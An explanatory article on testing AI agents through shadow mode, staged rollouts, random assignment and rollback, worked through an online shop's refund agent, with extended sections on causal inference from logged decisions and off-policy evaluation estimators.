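# Bounded intervention testing for AI systems: shadow mode, staged rollout and reversible autonomy

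## What does it mean to test an AI system by bounded intervention?

Testing an AI system by bounded intervention means letting it decide some real cases within limits its operators set beforehand. The operators want to learn how the system performs in actual use while limiting the harm from its mistakes. Tests before release cannot fully show them this. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guide to running large online services, starts from the premise that a test environment never quite matches the live service, so some defects will get through. Operators usually start with several related methods that do not affect live cases.

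Suppose an online shop receives 12,000 refund requests a day, or 500 an hour. A list of rules settles the simple requests, and staff decide the rest. The shop is considering giving the job to an AI agent, a system that uses tools to take a series of actions rather than only returning one answer. If a customer reported a broken mug, the agent would open the order, read the complaint, look at the photograph, check where the parcel went, and then either pay the refund or refuse it.

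A policy is anything that turns what the shop knows about a request into a decision, whether a rulebook, a statistical model or an agent. The shop's present mix of rules and staff is one policy. The agent is the candidate, the policy under test. For each request, a policy picks an action, which may be to pay, refuse, ask for a photograph or pass the case to a person. An outcome follows, sometimes weeks later, when the customer orders again, disputes the charge with the bank or turns out to have sent back an empty box. The shop's records of requests, actions and outcomes are its logged data.

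Exposure is the share or number of live requests that the candidate decides. At an exposure of 5%, the agent decides 600 requests a day, or 25 an hour. An intervention deliberately sets an action or policy, replacing whatever would usually determine it. Normally, a customer gets a refund because a rule applied or a staff member believed their story. If the shop instead randomly sends one request in twenty to the agent, nothing about the customer influences which policy handles the request. Without this, the reasons staff refuse a request are often related to how it would have turned out anyway, so conclusions about cause and effect drawn from the logs alone can be wrong.

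### The five limits

An intervention is bounded when the shop has fixed how many cases the agent decides, which actions it may take, how long the trial lasts, how much the shop is willing to lose, and how to return to the old policy. An ordinary launch, in which the shop switches all 12,000 requests to the agent and leaves them there, is also an intervention, but not a bounded one.

The familiar limits are the number of cases and the length of the trial. Google defines a canary, or small first release, as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change together with an evaluation of it. In its worked example, a faulty release that fails 20% of the requests it receives gets 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. At the same exposure, an agent that got one refund in five wrong would make 120 wrong decisions a day instead of 2,400. A shorter trial does less harm but also reveals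 less. Four hours is enough to detect an agent that keeps crashing, but far too short to detect one that pays fraudsters, because the evidence of fraud arrives weeks later with the bank disputes.

A cap on the number of cases limits the total damage only if the damage from each case is also limited. Google adds in a footnote that its arithmetic covers service availability, not incidents such as data leaks. An agent needs only one request to pay €40,000 instead of €40, or to email the customer list to a stranger. This is why the test also limits the agent's actions. The shop might let the agent pay refunds of up to €40 and require it to pass everything else to staff. It should not rely on the agent to enforce that limit itself. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) recommend that a separate component enforce permissions and budgets, whatever the language model proposes, in *MetaRoute-Bench*,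 a simulated comparison of policies that choose an agent's next step.

With both caps in place, the shop can work out the most it stands to lose in direct payments:

$$L_{\max} = r \times e \times t \times m$$

Here r is the number of requests an hour, e the exposure, t the hours that pass before the shop stops a failing agent, and m the largest loss on one request. With 500 requests an hour, 5% exposure, four hours and €40, the largest possible loss is €4,000. At full exposure it would be €80,000. The shop can also start from the loss it will accept. If it will risk only €2,000, it has to halve either the exposure or the time it takes to stop the agent. This assumes that cases don't affect one another. If customers hear that the agent pays without asking questions, more of them will send requests and r will rise above 500.

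The prepared way back consists of rollback and repair. Rollback, the return to the earlier version or policy, stops further harm. In software, this can be as simple as routing users back to the old version, as *Canary Release* (2014) describes, provided that version is still running. The shop's equivalent is keeping its refund staff on. Rollback doesn't undo decisions the agent has already made, so those need repair. The shop can repair a wrong refusal by paying the next day, if it finds out, but it will seldom recover a wrong payment. However, wrong refusals come at the customer's expense rather than the shop's, which is a decent reason to let a new agent pay small sums before it may refuse anyone.

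European law now includes versions of most of these limits. Article 60 of the EU AI Act governs trials of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system, must write a plan that sets the trial's locations, population and duration, and get a national authority to approve it. The trial may last up to six months and be extended once for up to another six. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law-enforcement uses, and may withdraw at any time. Qualified people must oversee the trial, and it must be possible for the system's decisions to be "effectively reversed and disregarded". After a serious incident, the provider must mitigate the problem immediately or else suspend or end the trial. The Article makes the provider liable for damage instead of setting a ceiling on loss.

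The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to let trials under Article 60 also cover high-risk AI in certain products that EU product legislation already regulates. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the wider rules apply. A refund agent would most likely fall outside Article 60, but a shop could reasonably copy the Article's list.

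### What each method changes

The shop has six ways of learning about the agent, and they differ mainly in what they do to customers.

| Method | What it changes in the world | Question it can answer | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logged data:** study the records of past requests | Nothing | What happened under the old policy? | The shop, if it acts on a misleading pattern |
| **Replay:** give the candidate stored past requests | Nothing, if the agent's tools are disconnected | What does the candidate do with these requests? | The shop, and the customers whose stored data the candidate reads |
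| **Shadow mode:** run the candidate on live requests, record its outputs and act on none | Nothing for the customer; the computers do more work | How does the candidate cope with today's requests, and where does it disagree with the present policy? | Mainly the shop, through cost and data handling |
| **Random toggle:** let a switch assign each request by lot to the old policy or the candidate | The decision that some customers receive | Does the candidate cause better or worse outcomes on average? | Customers whom the lot sends to the candidate, and the shop |
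| **Staged rollout:** raise the exposure step by step, with a check before each step | The decisions for a growing share of customers | Does anything break as exposure grows? | That growing share of customers, and the shop |
| **Wider autonomy:** allow the candidate more kinds of action, or less review | What the candidate can do in a single case | Does it use the new powers well when nobody checks first? | Everyone the new actions can reach |

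Strictly speaking, the first three rows contain no intervention, but operators still have to make sure that the system's outputs have no effect. For hospitals, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires that outputs in shadow mode neither enter the medical record nor influence a clinical decision. An agent with tools needs more care than a model that only returns a score. Google warns that artificial test traffic sent to a billing system might lead it to charge real credit cards. Similarly, a refund agent in "shadow mode" with a working payment tool would issue real refunds.

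Shadow mode doesn't show how customers react, because no customer ever receives the agent's decision. According to nlathia's *Shadow mode deployments*, an engineer's blog post about systems that make automated decisions, shadow mode can establish whether a system gives good answers, and an experiment then establishes whether those answers change what customers do. For any one request, the shop never observes the counterfactual, which is how the same customer would have behaved after a different decision. It can only compare groups, which random assignment makes comparable.

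The random toggle and the staged rollout both use a switch in the code to send some requests one way and some the other. Writers disagree about how strictly to separate them. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", where an A/B test compares two versions on separate groups of users. *Canary Release* advises against combining the two, partly because a canary should finish in minutes or hours while an A/B test can need days of data. nlathia complains of teams that call a staged rollout an experiment. Keeping them separate seems safer for the shop. Two hours at 5% exposure yield 50 requests, which is enough to notice that one in five fails but far too few to detect a slight drop in returning customers. If the shop picks the 5% at random, the rollout also produces usable data on whether customers return.

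### A common order, not a compulsory one

Many writers recommend using methods like these in order, from the least exposure to the most. Vidra and colleagues propose replay first, then shadow mode, then low-risk tasks under hard limits on cost and delay, and finally a randomised comparison. Bista (2026) lists six steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* and allows full deployment only after the operators have tested rollback and monitoring. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) goes from shadow evaluation through "bounded live authority" to release across the whole fleet. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six stages for a model that helps choose heart-rhythm drugs. The randomised trial is the fifth, after silent evaluation and an early study with clinicians, and before ongoing surveillance.

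The argument for this order is that each step puts more at stake than the one before, so a candidate that is going to fail should fail on stored requests, where it harms no customer. This is sensible, but it is not an experimental finding. Vidra and colleagues ran all 43,200 of their trials in a simulator and offer the four stages as advice for live use.

The sequence often changes with circumstances. Where cases are few and each one matters a great deal, as in fraud monitoring, operators may not want to send any of them to an untried system, and nlathia suspects that regulation may impede A/B tests of credit-scoring models. Such operators may have to decide without a randomised comparison. In other settings, an early step takes more effort than it is worth. Google finds that copying live traffic to a second system is often more complicated than running a canary. If the shop has only reworded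 its message asking for a photograph, it can reasonably go straight to a random toggle. A candidate that does badly during rollout can also return to replay, with the failed requests added to the stored set.

### Where the methods came from

Bounded intervention testing draws on earlier practices in software, lending and medicine. Canary releases are named after the caged birds that coal miners carried to warn them of gas, and *Canary Release* notes that the practice is older than the popularity of the name. In a well-documented early dark launch, Facebook (2008) prepared to open its chat feature to 70 million users practically overnight by having users' pages connect to the chat servers, check which friends were online and simulate sending messages, all without showing anything on screen. The engineers were testing whether the servers could handle the load, which is a narrower question than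 whether an agent decides well. Lenders developed champion and challenger models. Taylor, in *How to Get Started with Adaptive Control*, a post for the credit-scoring company FICO, describes continuous testing in which a champion makes most decisions and a small random share goes to a challenger. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* puts the challengers' share below 10%. Medicine contributed phased testing, in which a drug passes from small safety studies to large randomised trials and then to surveillance in general use. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, adapted these phases to AI in health care and pointed out where the analogy fails.

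"Bounded intervention testing" is not a standard name for these methods as a group, perhaps because of their mixed origins. Schermann, Cito and colleagues, in *We're Doing It Live*, group canary releases, dark launches, gradual rollouts and A/B tests under "continuous experimentation". Taylor uses the term "adaptive control", and the EU AI Act uses "testing in real world conditions". Most of the literature names only the individual methods, and even those names vary. Shadow mode is also called shadow deployment, dark launching or traffic teeing. In medicine it is called a silent trial, in which, as *The silent trial* explains, a model makes predictions about current patients that clinicians do not see. Although medicine has agreed on that name, hospitals vary hugely in how they run silent trials and what they measure, according to a review announced in Adelaide University's *Calls for global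 guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

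## Why can records of past decisions not show what a change would cause?

A small example shows how wrong the shop could be about cause and effect if it relied on its logs. Suppose the shop has already run an informal trial of the agent, covering 1,000 requests. A supervisor glanced at each request, gave the agent most of the easy ones and kept most of the hard ones for staff. The shop then checked every decision.

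| Requests | Sent to the agent | Agent's errors | Sent to staff | Staff errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 | 18 (4%) | 50 | 1 (2%) |
| Hard | 50 | 15 (30%) | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 33 (6.6%) | 500 | 91 (18.2%) |

In the bottom row, the agent's error rate is little more than a third of the staff's. Yet staff did better on both easy and hard requests. They look worse only because nine in ten of their requests were hard. If the shop had assigned requests at random, each would have received about as many easy ones as hard ones, and the error rates would have been 17% for the agent and 11% for staff. Difficulty is a confounder here because it influenced both who decided a request and whether the decision was wrong.

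If the shop recorded how difficult each request was, it can correct for this and calculate the error rates an experiment would have given, without running one. It weights the agent's error rate on each kind of request by that kind's share of all 1,000 requests. Half are easy and half are hard, so the agent's overall rate is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 30% = 17%. The same calculation for staff gives 11%.

If the shop did not record difficulty, it has only the bottom row, which a very different shop could also have produced. In that other shop, all requests could be equally hard, with true error rates of 6.6% for the agent and 18.2% for staff. Handing everything to the agent would then remove almost two thirds of the staff's errors, whereas in the original shop it would increase them by half. A million more records would not distinguish the two shops, because they would only make the estimates of 6.6%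 and 18.2% more precise. Without any assumptions, the shop knows that the agent got 33 requests wrong, but not how it would have done on the 500 it didn't handle. The agent's error rate on all 1,000 could be anything from 3.3% to 53.3%. For staff, the range is 9.1% to 59.1%.

A rough record of difficulty may not be enough either. Suppose the shop labels each request as easy or hard, and the labels are right 80% of the time whether the agent or staff decide the request. Adjusting for these labels gives 8.4% for the agent and 17.0% for staff, which is still the reverse of the true order.

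The 6.6% is a good forecast of the agent's errors as long as the supervisor keeps choosing the agent's requests in the same way, but it doesn't show what would happen if the supervisor stopped choosing them.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes these questions. $P(\text{error} \mid \text{agent})$ is the probability of an error among the requests that happened to reach the agent, which is 6.6%. $P(\text{error} \mid do(\text{agent}))$ is the probability of an error if the shop sends requests to the agent regardless of what they are like, which is 17%.

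*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the do-operator through a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable's value from its causes and from unobserved background factors. To work out the effect of do(X = x), one replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the shop, the replaced equation represents the supervisor's judgement about who should decide. Difficulty still makes errors more likely, but it no longer affects who gets the request. Assigning requests at random removes the same influence in practice, which is why *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) describes the operator as a model of a randomised trial.

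In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Seeing covers associations. In Pearl's example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Doing covers the effects of actions. Imagining covers counterfactuals, such as whether a customer who left after a refusal would have stayed if the shop had paid.

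Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate all three levels with an invented drug. A quarter of patients have an unrecorded natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps the resistant patients and harms the rest. Among patients who took it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. But only 25% would survive if everyone had to take it, compared with 40% if nobody took it. At the level of imagining, about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have lived if they had taken the drug, which no experiment can check directly because those patients are dead.

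In this example, the doctors' own choices keep about 44% of patients alive, more than either blanket rule would. The supervisor's choices should be compared with blanket rules in the same way. The informal trial produced 124 errors in 1,000 requests, or 12.4%, while staff alone would have made 11% and the agent alone 17%. Compared with using staff alone, the supervisor's choices halved the staff's workload and raised the error rate by 1.4 percentage points. If the shop considers only staff alone or the agent alone, it could miss the arrangement it would prefer.

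### Why the same records fit different causes

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. Even with only two variables, the records may not show which way the arrow points. Suppose staff handled 1,000 requests: 400 were flagged as suspicious and refused, 100 were flagged and paid, 100 were unflagged and refused, and 400 were unflagged and paid.

Perhaps staff look at the flag and then decide, refusing 80% of flagged requests and 20% of the others. If so, abolishing the flag would cut refusals from 50% to 20%. Or perhaps they decide first and tick the box afterwards to justify themselves, after 80% of refusals and 20% of payments. Abolishing the flag would then change nothing. Both accounts produce exactly the same four numbers, because any joint distribution splits either way:

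$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Timestamps might show that the flag came before the refusal, but a doctored photograph could still have caused both.

A treatment can have an effect even when records show no correlation between treatment and recovery. Bareinboim and colleagues give a two-variable example of this too, in which half the patients receive a treatment, half recover, and the two are statistically independent. Those records fit a useless treatment, but they also fit one that would cure a quarter of all patients, if doctors happen never to treat that quarter. Treating everyone would then raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

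Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that, for almost every structural causal model, complete observational records leave some questions about the effects of actions open. Complete knowledge of those effects, in turn, leaves some counterfactual questions open. The exceptions have measure zero, meaning that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one. They occur only in the step from effects to counterfactuals. For example, if X is a coin flip and Y always copies X, experiments settle the counterfactuals. The step from records to effects has no exceptions, because for every model there is another with identical records and different effects of action, a result that *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also sets out.

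The theorem applies to someone who has the records but makes no causal assumptions. It doesn't mean that nobody can ever learn causes from records, as people sometimes think. Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly reject that reading and spend much of their chapter on what one can infer from records with a partly known causal graph.

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows that when records cannot settle the causal graph of N variables, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough, and the worst case needs that many. An experimenter who can randomise only one variable at a time may need N − 1. For eight variables, four experiments are enough if several variables can be randomised at once, compared with up to seven if they cannot.

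Randomising several variables together reduces the number of experiments needed. To find the direction of an arrow between two variables, the experimenter must randomise exactly one of them. The experimenter therefore gives each of the eight variables a different three-digit binary number, and in each of three experiments randomises those with a 1 in the corresponding place. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair there is an experiment in which one variable is randomised and the other is not. The fourth "experiment" is observation with nothing randomised, which shows whether a pair has any direct link.

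These counts depend on strong assumptions. Eberhardt and colleagues assume no hidden common causes, no selective sampling and no feedback loops, and they treat the statistical relations in each experiment as known exactly. Customers who learn from one another's refunds would violate the no-feedback assumption. The shop can find out whether the agent makes more errors than staff by randomising only who decides, without mapping everything that affects refunds.

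### Outcomes that only one action reveals

Usually the shop can't check every decision, although the example so far has assumed that it can. After paying a refund, it may find that the box was empty or the photograph was stolen, but when it refuses one, often nobody learns whether the customer was honest.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. They studied bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. Released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, so a model's score on them can differ from its score on the whole group.

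Past lending records can test a model's disagreements with loan officers in only one direction. D'Amour (2025) found this when advising a small-loans company, as described in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. If an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right, but if the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

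Suppose the shop's staff paid 700 of 1,000 requests, and the agent, given the same requests afterwards, would have paid 760. They agree on paying 660, of which 20 later proved fraudulent. Staff refused the other 100 requests the agent would have paid, and anywhere from none to all of those could be fraudulent. So between 20 and 120 of the agent's 760 payments would have gone to fraudsters, or 2.6% to 15.8%. The shop has no evidence about the borderline requests that only the agent would pay, even though paying more of them was perhaps its main reason for wanting the agent.

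A randomised trial of one change only partly shows what a different change would cause. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues about a trial in which some human decision-makers receive AI advice and others don't. The trial can show how much the advice improves people's decisions, provided that outcomes depend only on the decision and not on who made it, and that one case doesn't affect another. For an AI deciding alone, the trial gives only a range for how good its decisions would be, although this range is narrower than the data from either group would give separately. Its width depends on how many cases the people refused and the AI would have accepted.

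The shop could get the missing outcomes by paying a small random share of the requests it would normally refuse, up to its €40 limit. This is a deliberate intervention, and the information costs the shop whatever it pays out on false claims.

### Can an agent learn causes from records?

An agent that learns by copying past decisions can make a related mistake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the model learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving very well but drives badly. An identical model trained with the dashboard hidden drives well.

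De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to a model's input. In the video game Pong, the model with this extra information predicted recorded moves better but scored lower when it played. They also cite a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues, in which a model given the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than a model without it, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train a network to act under many hypotheses about which inputs matter. They then choose among the hypotheses by asking an expert about situations where the resulting policies choose different actions, or by running the policies and comparing the results.

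A refund agent could easily make the brake-light mistake. If the shop's system creates a return label once staff approve a refund, an agent trained on finished records may learn to pay whenever there is a label. It would score almost perfectly on old requests, but a live request has no label yet when the agent has to decide.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, disagree with this diagnosis and blame feedback instead. They point out that the model in de Haan and colleagues' experiments can observe every relevant variable, so there is no hidden confounder. If a model brakes once by mistake, that braking becomes part of its next input and leads it to brake again, and it drifts into situations that the expert never demonstrated. With an error rate of ε per step, the total error over T steps can then grow as T²ε instead of Tε. Plain copying would work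 with unlimited data covering every situation and a model flexible enough to match the expert.

They seem right about confounding in the strict sense. But this makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust a score on old records, because under either explanation a model can do well on the records and badly in use. Their remedy also still needs a simulator in which the model can act.

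Later remedies mostly replace some of the interaction with prior knowledge. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) works from recordings alone, but relies on knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading input. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs no expert to question, but requires the ability to set the system's starting state. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) still call the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem" in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) tested driving models that explain their decisions in words. The models changed their decisions about as often when the researchers hid an irrelevant object as when they hid the cause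 of an accident, whereas people changed theirs only when the cause was hidden.

An AI system may still have causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent must have it if it copes with enough changes. The changes they consider, called local interventions, alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing the delivery time at three days or adding €10 to every price. Suppose an agent is told which change has occurred and makes the best possible decision after every such change and every random mixture of them. For almost all decision problems, an observer could then use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences its payoff.

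In the proof, the observer mixes two changes in varying proportions until the agent's best decision flips. The proportion at which it flips shows how the payoffs in the two situations compare, and enough of these comparisons determine the whole model.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the part of the world that determines its payoff, and that at least some changes in the world alter which decision is best. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects only the spread of payoffs and not their average. If the agent's regret, the shortfall from the best achievable payoff, is small but not zero, the observer can still recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out policies with low regret.

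The theorem's hardest requirement for the shop is that the agent cope with "every such change". An agent that has coped with a busy Christmas and a new courier has handled only two of endlessly many possible changes, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it. A refund agent also may not meet the first assumption, because generous payments may attract more false claims. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that change the world, but they don't prove it. The theorem doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy, because knowing the best decision under every intervention is already knowledge about doing. Richens and Everitt add that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data don't determine.

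An agent that only reads its training data can learn more about causes than Pearl's hierarchy might suggest, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained an agent purely to imitate an expert who first set each of five variables in turn, to see what changed, and then used the findings to push one variable as high as possible. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training records, but was a main influence on it in the test. The agent discovered this link by running its own experiments and earned close to the best possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues also tried Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. After four worked examples of a similar task, it could handle a kind of case missing from the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

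Lampinen and colleagues explain that passive data is "not necessarily strictly observational". For example, a language model trained on scientific papers reads reports of interventions. This is a good reason to think that a model trained on text can do more than repeat correlations. It helps less with the shop's records, because a supervisor chose who made which decisions. The agent also had to intervene during the test, because watching was not enough. Lampinen and colleagues worked with small, tidy systems and still expect active learning to be more effective.

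### Causal answers without an experiment

Researchers in medicine and economics often have to draw causal conclusions without running an experiment. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the main frameworks, states that this requires assumptions beyond those needed to describe associations.

The correction for difficulty was an example of back-door adjustment. For an action x, an outcome y and recorded confounders z, the formula is

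$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

The adjustment is valid if z accounts for every common cause of the action and the outcome, and includes nothing that the action affects. For instance, the shop should not adjust for whether the customer complained, because complaints partly result from the decision. The agent and the staff must also both have handled every kind of request. If the supervisor had kept all the hard requests for staff, the shop would have no agent error rate for hard requests to put into the sum. Reweighting the logs so that the agent and the staff have the same mix of requests requires the same conditions.

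An instrument is something that changes who decides but is otherwise unconnected with the outcome. It can show a change's effect even when nobody recorded the confounder, which here is how hard each request was. Suppose that on days when staff are short, the supervisor sends the agent an extra 20 of every 100 requests, easy and hard alike. On normal days the agent gets 35% of requests, and 12.1% of all decisions are wrong. On short-staffed days it gets 55%, and 13.3% are wrong. The extra 20 percentage points of requests added 1.2 points of error, so sending everything to the agent instead of staff would add 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 6 points, which is exactly the gap between 17% and 11%.

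The method's weak point is the "otherwise unconnected" condition, because overworked staff probably make more mistakes, which the method would attribute to the agent. The estimate also applies only to the requests that moved. If the extra requests the supervisor sent over had all been easy, the estimate would have been 2 points, which is correct for easy requests but far too low for the rest.

In a natural experiment, circumstances assign cases almost at random. New York City's courts assign bail judges to defendants more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. Economists have used this to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, an outcome missing from selectively labelled records. The shop might similarly use an outage that sent every request to the agent for an hour. It could also compare refunds just under a €40 limit, which go to the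 agent, with those just over it, which go to staff, although that would reveal little about refunds of €5.

### When the shop has to intervene

Statisticians call an effect identified if every causal model that fits both the data and the assumptions gives the same value for it. The shop can rely on its logs when the effect is identified under assumptions it has reason to believe. It needs an intervention if the models it cannot rule out give values different enough to change its decision.

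A strong enough assumption can always replace an experiment mathematically, but the logs alone often cannot confirm that the assumption is true. The best support for it is knowledge of how requests were assigned to whoever decided them. If a written rule assigned them using only recorded fields, with some chance of either result, the shop knows that its records include all the confounders, because it wrote the rule. If a supervisor assigned them at a glance, the records lack whatever the supervisor noticed. The shop then needs an instrument or a natural experiment, and if it has neither, it must intervene.

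The shop must also intervene when the old policy never took the action in question. If staff have always refused claims without a photograph, the shop has no evidence of what paying such claims would do. If the agent writes its own messages to customers, no past record shows how customers respond to them. The shop could assume that customers care only about the money, but that is the kind of assumption it wanted to test.

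Randomising who decides removes the need for assumptions about how requests reached the agent, but not for others, such as the assumption that one customer's refund leaves other customers' behaviour unchanged. If the shop can check the decisions, a one-day randomised trial at 5% exposure would normally reveal a gap of six percentage points. The trial would cause about 36 more errors than leaving everything to staff. Trusting the 6.6% figure and switching everything to the agent would cause about 720 more errors than staff every day.

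## What can logged decisions say about a policy that was never used?

The shop can sometimes estimate how an untried policy would have done on past requests, provided that the old policy decided partly at random and the shop recorded the probabilities. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do from data gathered under another. It could give the shop a first estimate for its agent before the agent decides any live requests.

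### Reweighting past decisions

Suppose the old policy was a program that gave each request a probability of payment and then chose at random, using that probability, whether to pay. Of 10,000 logged requests, 5,000 looked clear, and the program paid each of those with probability 0.9. The other 5,000 looked doubtful, and it paid each of those with probability 0.1. Of the requests it paid, the shop later found that 98% of the clear ones and 82% of the doubtful ones were genuine. The candidate policy pays every request, and the shop wants to know what share of those payments would go to genuine requests.

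Of the roughly 5,000 requests the program paid, 4,820 (96.4%) were genuine. This figure is too high for the candidate because nine in ten of the paid requests were clear. To correct for this, the shop weights each paid request so that it also represents similar requests the program refused. A clear request had a 0.9 chance of payment, so it counts 1/0.9 times, or about 1.1. A doubtful one had a 0.1 chance, so it counts 1/0.1 = 10 times. The 4,410 genuine clear requests then count as 4,900, and the 410 genuine doubtful ones as 4,100. The total is 9,000 out of 10,000, so the estimate for the candidate is 90%, which is correct.

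This is the inverse-propensity estimator. The propensity is the probability that the old policy gave to the action it took:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here n is the number of logged requests, xᵢ is one request, aᵢ is the action the old policy took, and rᵢ is the outcome, which is 1 for a genuine claim that the shop paid and 0 otherwise. The old policy's probabilities are μ and the candidate's are π. Because this candidate always pays, refused requests get a weight of zero, so the estimate doesn't depend on whether the refused customers were honest, which the shop seldom learns.

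The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can be far off. In a simpler log, suppose the old policy paid each request with probability 0.2 and 90% of claims were genuine. Each request adds 5 to the sum if the policy paid it and the claim was genuine, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and adds nothing otherwise. The variance of one request's contribution is 5² × 0.18 − 0.9² = 3.69. With 10,000 requests, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is √(3.69/10,000), about 0.019. If the old policy had paid with probability only 0.01, each weight would be 100 and the standard error about 0.094. An estimate of 75% would then be unsurprising, even though the true value is 90%.

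Part of this error comes from luck in how many requests the old policy happened to pay. At a probability of 0.01 it would pay about 100. If it happened to pay 120, of which 108 were genuine, the estimate would be 108 × 100 / 10,000, or an impossible 108%. The self-normalised estimator avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of requests:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

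In this case it gives 108/120, or 90%. It has a slight bias in small samples, but its chance error is usually smaller.

| Old policy's probability of paying | Requests paid, out of 10,000 | Weight of each | Standard error, plain | Standard error, self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 2,000 | 5 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | about 100 | 100 | 0.094 | 0.030 |

The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's predictions and uses the log to correct them:

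$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\, q(x_i, a) + w_i\,\big(r_i - q(x_i, a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The model q(x, a) predicts the outcome of taking action a on request x. The first part of the formula is its prediction for the candidate policy. The second is its average error on logged decisions, reweighted to match the candidate policy.

In the log of clear and doubtful claims, suppose the model wrongly predicts 96.4% for every payment. Its weighted average error is −6.4 percentage points, and the correction brings the estimate back to 90%. Now suppose the model correctly predicts 98% and 82%, but the shop has lost the probabilities and wrongly assumes 0.5 for every request. The plain estimate would again be 96.4%, but the doubly robust estimate would still be 90%, because the model's errors average zero in each group regardless of the weights. The estimator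 is called "doubly" robust because only the predictions or the probabilities have to be correct. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. Good predictions also reduce the chance error, because the large weights then multiply only the model's errors.

### What the estimates take for granted

The shop has to record each action's probability at the time of the decision. A probability reconstructed later may be wrong, because the program may have changed or a field it used may hold a new value.

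The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take on the same kind of request, a condition statisticians call overlap.

A third assumption is that no hidden confounder affected both the action and the outcome. This holds automatically if the shop made each decision at random with known probabilities. If staff decided, the shop must estimate the probabilities from its records, and the conditions for back-door adjustment apply again. In the example, a shop that never recorded which claims looked doubtful would estimate a probability of 0.5 for every request and get a final estimate of 96.4%.

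Finally, how one request is handled must not change the outcome of another. The 90% comes from customers who wrote to a stricter shop, so it would be a poor forecast for a shop known to pay every claim.

### Actions the old policy never took

Many real policies have no randomness. Suppose the shop's rule was to pay every claim with a photograph and refuse every claim without one. Of 10,000 claims, 8,000 had photographs, and 92% of those were genuine. The shop wants to know how a candidate policy that pays every claim would perform.

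The plain estimator gives 7,360/10,000, or 73.6%, because it in effect treats every claim without a photograph as false. The self-normalised estimator gives 92%, which assumes that those claims are honest as often as the others. The log supports neither assumption. The true figure could be anything from 73.6% to 93.6%, depending on how many of the 2,000 unpaid claims are honest.

*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that if an AI agent's old policy never takes an action in some situation, collecting more of its runs does not guarantee that the estimate approaches the truth.

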